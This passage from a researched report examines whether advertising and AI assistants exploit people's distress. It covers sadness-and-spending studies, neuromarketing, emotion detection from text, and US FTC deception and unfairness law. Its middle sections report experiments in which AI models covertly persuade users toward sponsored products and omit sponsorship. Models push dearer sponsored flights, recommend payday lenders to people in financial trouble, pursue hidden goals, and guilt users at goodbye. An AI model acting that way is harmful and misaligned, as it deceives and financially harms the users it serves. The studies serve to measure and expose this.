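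Garg and colleagues then combined their result with the 2004 one in a meta-analysis and got a d of 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.77. The two studies share an author. When they used a stricter method that allows the true effect to differ between studies, the result was marginal (p = 0.07). A study needs about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, but the 2004 experiment had about 33 per group and the 2018 one about 55. Garg and colleagues call for larger tests across several laboratories.

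Other attempts to use emotion to change how much people value things have had mixed results. Xu, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Emotions on Stated Preferences for Environmental Change*, showed happy, sad or neutral clips to 298 people in New Zealand and asked them to choose between beaches that differed in water quality, fish stocks and distance from home. The clips had no significant effect on how much people would give up for a cleaner beach, which matched an earlier null result from the same design. However, the choices were hypothetical and didn't involve anything people could own, so the experiment might well miss any effect of sadness on the desire for new possessions.

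Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, showed 186 students a frightening film scene, news footage about mad cow disease or a neutral clip, and then measured how much they valued lotteries with a real £12 prize. The emotional clips changed valuations, and the news footage had more effect than the film, but only among men. The students who reported more fear were not the ones whose valuations changed, so it is unclear whether the intended emotion was responsible. A related finding is that happiness makes people more patient about money. FORRT's *Happiness and Time Preference*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, which failed.

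Sadness probably raises what people will pay for small goods, but by less than the early studies suggested. It is harder to say whether the effect extends to bereaved people or to decisions such as taking out a loan, because the experiments tested a few minutes of sadness about a film character and purchases such as a water bottle. They also deliberately kept the emotion unrelated to the purchase. An ad that offers a widow relief from loneliness would connect the two, which could make it much more effective or could put her off.

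Buying something may also help a sad person. Garg and colleagues cite research in which making shopping choices reduced people's lingering sadness, apparently by restoring a sense of control. So evidence that sad people spend more does not by itself show that the spending harms them.

### Sad people can be harder to persuade

Being persuaded by a message is different from valuing a water bottle more highly. Bless, Bohner and colleagues (1990), in *Mood and persuasion*, ran two experiments with a total of 162 female students. In the first, they presented a message that contradicted participants' existing views. Sad participants changed their minds only if the arguments were strong. Happy participants were equally persuaded by strong and weak arguments, unless the researchers told them to pay attention to the content. This suggests that a company with only weak arguments for its product would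 have more success with happy customers than with sad ones.

In the second experiment, however, strong arguments no longer had any advantage over weak ones when sad participants had to do another task while receiving the message. Sad people seem to examine a message more closely when they have attention to spare. The widow has stopped sleeping, so she may have less attention to give.

Agitation may matter more than sadness. *Victimization mechanisms and countermeasures in telecom network fraud*, a recent review of fraud research, cites work in which both older and younger people became more susceptible to misleading ads when they were emotionally aroused. Someone panicking about overdue rent might therefore be easier to mislead than someone quietly grieving. *The Effect of Incidental Emotions on Judgments and Behavior in Unrelated Situations*, by Wyer, Dong and colleagues, reviews the effects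 of many emotions, including guilt, envy, hope and nostalgia. Some of these may have opposite effects, so a test that grouped all kinds of distress together could miss them.

### Brain scans, skin sensors and facial coding

Neuromarketing researchers use instruments to measure emotional responses to marketing. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity by a few seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Skin conductance rises when people sweat, which shows that they are aroused but not whether they feel delight or dread. Facial coding software scores expressions against standard patterns. The program that Xu and colleagues used scored six emotions from 0 to 1 in each video frame, at 30 frames a second.

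Several studies have used such data to predict what large numbers of people will buy. *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures* (Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015) compared volunteers' responses to television ads with advertising elasticities, which measure how much sales rise when a company advertises more. Of the methods tested, fMRI explained the most variation beyond what questionnaires explained. The strongest predictor was activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in anticipating rewards. MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* described the project at an earlier stage and judged that it wasn't definitive.

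In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned the brains of 30 people while they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding site. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, forecast which projects were funded online weeks later, but the participants' own decisions did not. A second study in the article had the same pattern.

The proposed explanation is fairly simple. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, treat the value of an option to a person as the sum of two parts:

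value to this person = value shared with other people + value particular to this person

They argue that the first emotional reaction, visible in the nucleus accumbens, mostly reflects what people have in common. Later deliberation adds personal considerations, such as memories or a bank balance, which help predict that person's choice but add noise to a forecast of what a crowd will choose.

To test this, they used data from 37 people in the crowdfunding task and 40 in a video-viewing task to try to forecast the choices of much larger groups online. The laboratory group's choices explained 10% of the variation in the crowdfunding projects' popularity, and adding brain activity raised this to 31%. For the videos, the figure rose from under 1% to 23%. Some of the gain is automatic because adding predictors almost always improves a model's fit, and the models covered only a few dozen projects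 or videos. But activity in the nucleus accumbens was a significant predictor in both tasks. It also worked about equally well whether or not the online group resembled the laboratory group, whereas forecasts based on the laboratory group's choices were worse when the groups were less alike.

*The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* (Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues, 2023) used brain scans to predict sales at a restaurant chain. A corrected table shows that models with brain data did better than models that used only the characteristics of the food, participants' choices and survey answers.

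The cheaper instruments that advertisers more often use have a worse record. *From metric to model* (Ramsøy, 2026) describes a comparison in which several neuromarketing companies measured responses to the same ads. Their scores for "engagement", the most widely used measure in the business, had little or no correlation with one another. Ramsøy adds that skin conductance is sensitive to room temperature and electrode placement. He is affiliated with Neurons, a company in this field, so he has an interest in higher standards that his own products might meet, but the finding reflects badly on the whole industry. Facial coding also did poorly in the beach experiment, where sad clips changed the moods people reported but not the expressions the software detected.

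These studies have less to do with vulnerability than it might seem, because they test which ads or projects will appeal to a crowd, not whether a particular person is easier to sell to on a bad night. Genevsky (2017) writes in *Can neuroforecasting predict market behaviour?* that the method seems to work for comparing good things such as films and cookies, and that other brain regions might be involved in more negative choices. Arranging a funeral or borrowing to cover the rent would surely count as negative.

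An ad system can work without a valid measure of emotion. Ramsøy points out that click prediction succeeds without assuming any psychological theory.

### Reading emotion from text

Assistants have plenty of text to use as a signal of emotional state. In 2018 Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues obtained the Facebook posts and medical records of 683 consenting hospital patients, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression. Given one patient with a diagnosis and one without, a model trained on the language of their earlier posts ranked the diagnosed patient as more likely to be depressed 69% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, but a company that used the model to judge individual users would make many errors.

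Depression is a lasting condition, though, and ad timing depends on passing states. Ethan Kross and colleagues (2019) compared people's Facebook posts with how they said they felt at the time. Counting positive and negative words in the posts did not predict those feelings, but human judges who read the posts could predict them to some extent. Current language models can interpret a whole passage much as those judges did, so older word-counting results are weak evidence of what an assistant could detect.

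Chats are also easier to interpret than public posts, because people write to an assistant to be understood. The widow's distress is clear from her messages, and OpenAI's sensitive-context exclusion depends on software recognising distress like hers. Distress is harder to recognise when people mention their troubles in passing, joke about them or don't mention them. A system can also mistake the subject of a message for the writer's mood, as when a nurse asks about grief for a training course.

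The claim that software can infer emotion from text is well supported for feelings people express, but much less so for feelings they keep to themselves. Detecting expressed feelings may be enough for advertising, since a company can profit from some distressed users without finding all of them.

### Matching ads to the person and the moment

The best-known field evidence on psychological targeting concerns personality. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues reported three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook let advertisers select users by what they had "liked", but not by personality. So the researchers defined two audiences using Likes that earlier data had shown to be more common among extraverts or among introverts.

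Researchers wrote one set of ads for extraverts and another for introverts for an online beauty retailer, then aimed both sets at both audiences. The odds of a purchase were about 54% higher when the ad matched the audience's personality. Two further campaigns, for a crossword app and a puzzle game, also did better with matched wording. However, the beauty ads reached about 3.1 million women and led to only 390 sales, or roughly one for every 8,000 women. A large relative gain can therefore mean very few extra sales, although it may still be worthwhile for an advertiser that pays little to reach each person.

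Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned the ads at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook then decides who in that audience sees each ad, and it favours people it expects to respond. The extraverts who saw the extravert ad may therefore have differed from those who saw the introvert ad, for example by being younger or more inclined to buy make-up. In that case, some of the difference in sales would come from who saw each ad and not from its wording.

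Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results, because it would have had to find better customers for the extravert ad in one audience and for the introvert ad in the other, and to produce a similar pattern in separate campaigns. This makes the simplest version of the objection less plausible, since an ad that attracted better customers in every audience would not look like a matching effect. But Facebook optimises delivery separately within each audience, which could produce such a pattern. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues showed in 2019 that Facebook delivered ads with identical targeting settings to very different groups of people, depending on the ads' images and text. The campaigns are therefore decent evidence that matched ads sold more, but weaker evidence about how much of the gain came from the matching. Experiments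 in which an AI does the persuading can avoid this problem, because the researchers decide who receives which message.

Matz and colleagues studied extraversion, which is a stable trait rather than a passing emotional state. Their result, if correct, makes it more plausible that wording an ad for someone's emotional state would work, but they did not vary when people saw the ad.

Weather provides some indirect evidence on timing, since it affects mood and advertisers don't control it. In *Sunny, Rainy, and Cloudy with a Chance of Mobile Promotion Effectiveness* (2017), Chenxi Li, Xueming Luo and colleagues studied mobile promotions sent to more than six million people in China. People bought more, and sooner, in sunny weather than in cloudy weather, and they bought less in the rain. This counts against a general rule that low moods increase sales, but it doesn't refute the laboratory work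 on sadness, because weather changes what people do as well as how they feel.

A proper test would need four groups, distressed and calm users who see an ad and distressed and calm users who don't, because distressed people may buy more even without advertising. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3% of distressed users and 2% of calm users book a room after seeing a hotel ad. If 2% of distressed users and 1% of calm users would have booked without the ad, it added one percentage point in both groups, and the advertiser gained nothing by waiting until users were distressed. To measure this, a platform would have to withhold the ad at random from some distressed and some calm users. Platforms routinely run experiments of this form, but they would have an obvious reason not to publish this one, and a company that excludes sensitive conversations would have little data for it anyway.

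### Facebook and insecure teenagers

The nearest precedent for selling access to emotional states comes from Facebook. In May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked 23-page document by Facebook executives in Australia. According to the newspaper, the document described how the company could tell from posts, photos and other activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or "a failure", and could identify moments when they needed a confidence boost. The document covered 6.4 million high-school students, older students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand, some as young as 14.

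Facebook called the article's premise misleading and said that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said that a researcher had done the analysis, using anonymous and aggregated data, to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used it to target ads. Facebook acknowledged that the analysis had been shared with an advertiser and had not gone through its normal research review.

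These statements could all be true. A company can study when teenagers feel worthless and present the results to a client without building a tool for targeting them at those moments. An advertiser could still use the aggregated results without identifying anyone, for example by running more ads on the days or at the hours when the analysis found that young people felt worst.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, gave a different account to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She testified that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and that it shared this information with advertisers. In one of her examples, a girl who deleted a selfie might then see an ad for a beauty product, on the assumption that she was unhappy with how she looked. Meta, as the company is now called, said her testimony was "divorced from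 reality and riddled with false claims".

Wynn-Williams worked at the company when the document leaked, so she is a better witness than most. She had also just published a critical memoir, and Meta was in a legal dispute with her over it. The delivery logs and advertiser settings that could settle the disagreement are not public. The leaked document is good evidence that people inside a large advertising company thought a client would value information about teenagers' low moments. Neither the document nor her testimony includes sales figures, so even if she is right about the targeting, it is unknown whether the girls who deleted their selfies bought more beauty products than they otherwise would have.

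## How strongly can an AI assistant steer what people buy?

An AI assistant instructed to persuade people can strongly influence which product they choose. In one large experiment, 61% of participants picked a sponsored book when an assistant promoted such books, compared with 22% of those who used a search page that listed sponsored books first. An assistant that listed sponsored books first without promoting them had little more effect than the search page.

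Most participants in this and similar experiments were ordinary adults in no particular mood, so the results measure an assistant's baseline influence. They don't show how much more influence it would gain by adapting to a user's distress.

### An experiment with e-books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, believing they would receive it. The researchers treated a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, without telling participants. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and someone with no reason to favour them would pick one about 20% of the time.

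One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four groups chatted with an assistant that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest available in early 2026. Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, it received five books, one of them sponsored. The four chat groups differed in what the assistant did with the sponsored book.

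| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

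The last column shows what share of the books each participant named as promoted were sponsored, averaged over the group. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and most noticed none. In the third group, only 22% reported any steering, but those who did were usually right about which books the assistant had favoured.

A company that hid its persuasion to avoid detection would have lost about a third of the sponsored choices that open persuasion produced, but it would still have gotten many more than with placement alone. Results were similar across the five models, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on one company's training.

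The models almost always praised the sponsored books. They also made the alternatives look worse, attaching caveats or warnings to them far more often and often giving them flat, brief descriptions. These two tactics were most strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book, followed by linking the sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes. The models chose their tactics during each conversation, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. For example, a reader who was easy to please might have prompted more personal recommendations and also been easier to persuade.

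The personal recommendations are the tactic closest to exploitative selling. A model that can recommend a thriller based on someone's love of Agatha Christie can presumably recommend a hotel based on the widow's dread of the weekend. Salvi and colleagues didn't test whether that would work better or offend her.

### Which book, or whether to buy one

Everyone in the experiment had come to choose a book. Persuading someone to take one book over another is easier than selling a book to someone who didn't want one.

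The researchers partly addressed this by letting participants swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models genuinely convinced people, because those who had been talked into an unwanted book should have taken the cash more often. That is reasonable, but most people in every group took the dollar even though the average price in the catalogue was $7.40, so few of them can have felt strongly about their choice. The persuasion shifted choices from other books to sponsored ones, without measurably increasing the number of people who valued their book at more than $1.

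The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. Most people kept to their decision, but the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by about one point in the search group.

There is some evidence that a model can also affect whether people buy at all. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The researchers attribute this to the positive framing that models add when they summarise. If they are right, an assistant can raise sales without any commercial instruction, so an auditor cannot infer sponsorship from an enthusiastic recommendation alone.

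### What this implies for labelled ads

OpenAI says the chat model doesn't promote ChatGPT's standard ad cards, so their closest match among the five groups is the chat with neutral descriptions. In that group, 26.8% chose a sponsored book, 4.4 points more than with the search page, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Appearing in a chat probably doesn't by itself make an ad card much more persuasive.

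The match is imperfect, though. The sponsored books appeared unlabelled in the assistant's own list, which may have made them more effective than a separate card would be. But their descriptions were neutral, while advertisers write their cards to sell. Small effects can also be worth a lot of money. At 26.8%, the sponsor gets about a third more choices than the 20% expected by chance, an increase most advertisers would be very happy with.

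The danger is greater when the model itself tries to sell the product. Microsoft's ad voice and OpenAI's Sponsored Agents are closer to the persuasion groups than to the placement group, though how aggressively they sell depends on their instructions.

The "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce persuasion, even though participants also got a warning beforehand. Participants chose what the assistant was promoting 5.7 percentage points less often with labels, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. The comparison is a little less secure because the labelled group took part a few weeks after the unlabelled one. The labels may have helped somewhat, but more than half of the participants still chose what the assistant was promoting. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to how the assistant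 argued.

No group saw labels on books that the assistant merely placed first, so the experiment doesn't show how well a label works on an ordinary ad card, which is what most ChatGPT users see.

### Ads that people liked until they knew

An earlier experiment, with an older model, also found that people miss ads inside answers. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT, inferred each user's interests, demographics and personality from what they wrote, and worked relevant products into its replies. The researchers divided 179 people among a version without ads, one with unlabelled ads and one that disclosed its ads.

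Even with the disclosure, 49% of participants did not notice any ads. People often saw that the chatbot mentioned a product but didn't think of this as advertising. They rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than ad-free ones. Once they learned about the ads, they described the practice as manipulative and intrusive.

If Tang and colleagues had measured only satisfaction, they would have concluded that hidden ads improved the chatbot. Trust scores like those from OpenAI's pilot would therefore be a poor way to detect whether ads are steering a chatbot's answers, even if they work for ad cards, which are much easier to spot.

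### How readily models favour a sponsor

Salvi and colleagues instructed their models to persuade. An operator might give a vaguer instruction that leaves open how far the model should favour the sponsor over the user. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in situations like this. It used scripted requests and no human shoppers, so its figures show what models recommend, not what people buy.

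In the main test, the model served as the assistant on a flight-booking website, and a customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The options were two broadly similar economy flights, one priced at $500 to $699 and the other, from a sponsoring airline, at $1,200 to $1,500. The website instructed the model to prioritise sponsoring airlines but did not require it to recommend them.

Wu and colleagues set out seven ways in which a model could put the company ahead of the user. Their results for each were:

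1. **Recommending the dearer sponsored flight.** 18 of the 23 models did this more than half the time. Rates ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus among the leading models.
2. **Interrupting a purchase.** When the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight, GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored one in 81% to 94% of cases, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did.
3. **Describing the sponsored flight more favourably.** Grok 4.1 Fast did this about 95% of the time that it mentioned the flight, and Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.
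4. **Leaving out the sponsorship.** On average, models that brought up the sponsored flight failed to say it was sponsored 65% of the time.
5. **Leaving out an unfavourable price.** This was less common, at 21% on average, and mostly involved weaker models.
6. **Promoting a service the user didn't need.** All the models tested solved a maths problem when asked, but Grok 4.1 Fast also advertised a study service 47% of the time. GPT-5.1 never did.
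7. **Recommending a harmful service.** Nine of ten models recommended payday lenders to people in financial trouble at least 60% of the time.

The researchers found no false statements about the flights. The models favoured the sponsor through what they mentioned and how warmly they described it, so a check for factual errors would have missed the problem.

Operators can reduce this behaviour, but not reliably. Many models recommended the sponsored flight less often when instructed to act only in the customer's interests, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, often more than 90% of the time. All of these models have successors, which may behave differently, so an auditor would need to test the version in use.

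### Richer customers got the harder sell

Most models recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off than to those who seemed poor. The average rates across models were 64.1% and 48.6%. One might expect the reverse if models exploited customers' weaknesses. Only three weaker models recommended the flight more often to customers who seemed poor, and the difference was small in two of them.

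Wu and colleagues examined this further by telling the models how much money the customer had, from $400 to $200,000, and what commission the website would earn. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) ÷ customer's wealth + γ × commission

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that the model recommends the sponsored flight divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the equation, α is the model's general tendency to favour the sponsor, β is how much it responds to the customer's cost, and γ is how much it responds to the website's earnings. Suppose the fares are $600 and $1,350. The extra $750 is half the wealth of someone with $1,500 but only 0.5% of the wealth of someone with $150,000, so a model with a high β would treat these two customers very differently.

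Most models responded to the cost to the customer, but less consistently to the commission. They still recommended the expensive flight an average of 21% of the time when the customer could afford only the cheaper one, and 32% of the time when the customer couldn't afford either.

The results don't establish that models go easier on vulnerable people, because the two groups of customers differed in both wealth and worry. The customers who seemed well off were surgeons, lawyers and executives flying to a concert, a holiday or a visit to friends. Those who seemed poor worked in warehouses or fast food, or supported relatives, and they were flying because a relative's care had fallen through or a friend was going through something serious. If worry made models push harder and poverty made them hold back, the two effects would partly cancel out, and models could still appear to go easier on the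 poorer customers. To separate the effects, researchers would need to include cases such as a surgeon flying to help a sick friend and a warehouse worker flying to a concert.

The pattern also varied with the task. When the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight, two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 Next, mentioned the sponsored alternative to 53% and 55% of poorer customers respectively, compared with 31% of richer ones. The models reasoned before answering in these tests; when they didn't, the gap shrank for Llama and almost disappeared for Qwen. An auditor who tested one model on one task could therefore misjudge which customers face more sales pressure.

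### Payday loans for people in trouble

The loan test is the closest of these to commercial exploitation of vulnerable people. The simulated users asked for advice about money problems, such as being a few hundred dollars short on rent or unable to pay for a younger brother's insulin. One had just gambled away his life savings. Wu and colleagues instructed the model to promote two payday lenders, which they describe as predatory, when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit.

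That condition gave the models an easy reason to decline. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in at most 1% of cases, while the other nine models did so in at least 60%, and some in 100%. Claude's low rate shows that the instruction did not make the high rates unavoidable.

A recommendation in this test could include warnings or list the lender after better options, so not every one would necessarily lead to harm. More importantly, every user in the test was in money trouble, and there was no matched control, such as someone with savings who asked how to finance a laptop. The test therefore can't show that hardship made the models promote loans more, only that obvious hardship often failed to stop them. That may be just as harmful to someone whose rent is due, but it is weaker evidence of persuasion that targets users' emotional state.

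### Hidden aims and manipulative tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested how people respond to AI agents that secretly try to steer them toward a particular option. In the experiment, 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions, such as a purchase or a conflict with someone, with one of three agents. One agent tried to help, another had a hidden objective, and the third had both a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics.

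For financial decisions, the odds that people rated the hidden option above the best one were 5.2 times as high with the second agent as with the helpful one, and 8.0 times as high with the third. Odds ratios can sound larger than the change in probability they describe. If 20% of people preferred the hidden option with the helpful agent, an odds ratio of 5.2 would mean about 57% did with the second. That is still a very large effect, although the decisions were hypothetical, so participants had nothing to lose.

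There was no clear evidence that the psychological tactics helped overall. Giving the assistant a hidden aim was enough to steer people's choices, so an operator could exploit customers without knowing any psychology.

AI advice can also steer people who are good at making decisions, though vulnerable people may be easier to steer. In an experiment by Joshua Greubel, Henrik Guhling and Fabian Herweg, biased AI advice turned people away from the best investment, including some who would have chosen well on their own (University of Bayreuth, 2026).

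*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, tested manipulation directly in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and they tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that argued for one side, and others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in some conversations, and in the others they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

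The researchers had another model look for eight manipulative tactics in the conversations about policy, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. Yet people's minds and behaviour often changed about equally under both sets of instructions.

Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change in people's views and behaviour. People may resent emotional pressure, or the model may have used it when someone was already resisting. The researchers can't tell which, because they didn't assign the individual tactics at random. They also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

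An auditor who counts guilt appeals in transcripts learns how the assistant treats people but not how much it sells, and both can matter. A reply that uses a widow's dead husband to sell her a hotel room is objectionable even if she ignores it, and a polite, factual reply with a hidden aim might get her to book.

The spending results were also mixed. In the investment studies, people who talked to the model were more likely to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy than people who read the cards. In the supplement studies, where people could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the product, the model made no significant difference. So an assistant with a hidden goal does not always increase spending, as it did in the e-book study. But the cards were unusually persuasive in the supplement studies, and participants found the model there repetitive and less helpful. Akbulut and colleagues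 suspect that the model's safety training on health topics may have contributed. A model without those safeguards, or a more persuasive one, might have sold more.

### Emotional pressure when people say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, provide some evidence from live products. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. The chatbots answered roughly four in ten with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

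In controlled experiments with about 3,300 American adults, the manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, which gives companies some reason to avoid such tactics.

This shows that emotional wording at a well-chosen moment can change what people do. However, the experiments measured how long people stayed and how many messages they sent, not what they bought. The apps made the appeal when a user said goodbye, so they could use the same guilt appeal on a cheerful user as on a lonely one. It might affect the lonely user more, but the experiments didn't compare the two.

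### Nobody here varied the customer's mood

None of the experiments described above randomly assigned people to an emotional state and then measured what they bought from an AI. Salvi and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and the experiment with hidden objectives all varied what the assistant did. Wu and colleagues varied the customer, but the customers were scripted, and the scripts paired worry with low income. Akbulut and colleagues list the exploitation of vulnerable people as a subject for future work.

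The missing figure can't be worked out from the existing ones. In the laboratory, sadness seems to raise what people will pay for small goods, and a persuasive assistant can more than double the share of people who choose a sponsored book. The two effects might reinforce each other, or they might work separately, so that an assistant persuades sad and calm people equally well. Sad people might also be harder to persuade, since in some experiments they examined arguments more closely.

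Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by showing people either a sad or a neutral film clip, then sending them to a shop with either a neutral or a persuasive assistant. If the rates were close to those in the e-book experiment, they would need roughly 700 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the effect of persuasion between the two moods. The total, about 2,800 people, is not many more than Salvi and colleagues recruited.

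A film clip is a poor substitute for bereavement or unpaid rent in an experiment, and no ethics board would let researchers cause either. Researchers could instead recruit people who are already grieving or in debt, but those people would differ from the comparison group in other ways, and the researchers would be trying to manipulate them while they were vulnerable.

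## What does US law forbid, and what did the FTC prove in its dark-pattern cases?

US law forbids companies to deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, but it has no general rule against timing an ad to someone's grief. A legal challenge to such an ad would be strongest if the ad misled people or led them into serious financial harm, and weakest if it was truthful, labelled and easy to ignore.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has obtained large settlements over dark patterns, interface designs that impair or subvert a user's choice, but courts ruled on very few of its allegations. Its best evidence came from companies' own messages and experiments, and none of the cases depended on how a customer was feeling.

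The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Deception and unfairness are separate tests, and either is enough to make a practice illegal. Consumers can't sue under Section 5, but the states have similar laws, many of which let consumers sue.

### When an ad is deceptive

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement. It has three elements:

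1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead. The FTC doesn't have to show that it actually misled anyone.
2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do about a product.

Under the second element, when a company directs a practice at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would react. Its examples are children, the elderly and the terminally ill, who might be particularly susceptible to exaggerated claims about cures. It judges an ad directed at doctors from the viewpoint of a reader with a doctor's knowledge. According to a note, these groups are only examples, and whether another group counts depends on the facts of each case.

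Recently bereaved people could therefore qualify, even though their condition is temporary. If the hotel's ad promised that two nights by the sea would "lift the weight of your loss", most people would dismiss the claim as exaggeration, and the FTC generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration. But a widow who has stopped sleeping might take it as a real promise of relief. For her reading to count, the investigator would first have to show that the ad was aimed at people like her or mainly affected them.

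The test is much less useful against "Two nights from $180" on a labelled card, if the hotel and the price are real. The ad is equally true whenever she sees it. She doesn't know that her distress caused it to appear, and she might care a good deal if she knew. But the FTC treats an omission as deceptive only if it makes something the company said, or a reasonable expectation it created, misleading. A case based on timing alone would probably fail at the first element.

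A company's own promises could supply the missing statement. OpenAI's help page, for example, rules out ads in sensitive chats. If ads regularly appeared beside conversations about a recent death, the FTC could argue that this claim is false. The FTC presumes that express claims are material. OpenAI could point to its longer policy, which allows for passing references, but the FTC's view is that accurate details may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Occasional filter mistakes would make a much weaker case than a regular pattern.

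Answer steering is more exposed to a deception claim. If an assistant presents a paid recommendation as its own advice, it misleads users about why they are seeing it. The 1983 statement cites encyclopaedia sellers who misrepresented the purpose of their first contact with customers, and says that telling the truth later doesn't necessarily cure the violation. In a 2023 staff post called *The Luring Test*, FTC lawyer Michael Atleson applied similar reasoning to AI, writing that people should know if an AI product's response is steering them because of a commercial relationship. The post doesn't bind the agency. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which few readers spotted the promoted books, would help show that people are misled.

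That argument applies equally to a cheerful customer, though. The widow's distress might make the harm worse, but the FTC wouldn't need to prove her distress, and winning such a case would not show that anyone had targeted her emotional state.

### When an ad is unfair

Unfairness doesn't require a misleading message, so it suits a truthful ad shown at a vulnerable moment better than deception does. The FTC's 1980 Unfairness Statement set three conditions. The injury to consumers must be substantial, consumers must not have been reasonably able to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. Congress later wrote this test into the FTC Act. Under the Act, public policy can't be the primary basis for a finding of unfairness (Fair, 2019), so the FTC can't win just by arguing that selling to the bereaved offends public policy.

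Substantial injury is usually financial. A hotel room that the widow enjoys and buys at the normal price is barely an injury. A high-interest loan taken out because the rent is overdue is much more likely to qualify. Small losses can also count if they affect many people. If a million distressed users each wasted $20 on something they wouldn't otherwise have bought, they would lose $20 million in total.

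The FTC would have difficulty showing that users wouldn't otherwise have bought the product. The statute covers practices that are likely to cause injury, so the FTC need not wait for losses. But it would still need some evidence that showing people the ad during distress makes them buy things to their detriment, and the public evidence for this consists mostly of small laboratory studies of sadness. Feeling upset or exploited is not ordinarily enough to establish injury. The Unfairness Statement says emotional effects might count in an extreme case where tangible injury is clearly demonstrated, and compares this with the ban on harassing late-night phone calls by debt collectors.

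A company would say that the widow could avoid the harm by ignoring the card, closing it, turning off ads or paying for an ad-free plan. The FTC normally expects people to protect themselves in this way, but it makes an exception when a seller unjustifiably creates or exploits an obstacle to their free choice. Acute distress could be such an obstacle, and people can hardly guard against a method of targeting they don't know about. Paying for an ad-free plan is also a poor remedy for someone in debt. But she is still free to ignore an ordinary ad card, which is a real weakness in the case.

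The company's best argument on benefits is that advertising pays for a free assistant. That would matter a lot if the FTC were trying to ban all ads, but the relevant benefit here is only what comes from timing ads to users' distress. OpenAI already promises to keep ads out of sensitive conversations, which suggests that a free service can survive without that revenue. The company could reply that filters make mistakes and that stricter filters would block useful ads. The FTC does weigh such drawbacks, including the costs of the remedy itself.

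### "Highly susceptible" buyers

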